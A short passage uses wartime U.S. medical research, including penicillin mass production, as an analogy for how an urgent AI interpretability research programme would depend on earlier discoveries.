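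During the Second World War, the American government mostly funded medical research on specific problems that it wanted solved quickly. The programme contributed to the mass production of penicillin and to new treatments for malaria, and it is the best case here for directing research when time is short. But Alexander Fleming had discovered penicillin in 1928, so the wartime researchers could build on an existing finding. An urgent interpretability programme would also depend on earlier research, and it would have to make any necessary discovery that was still missing.
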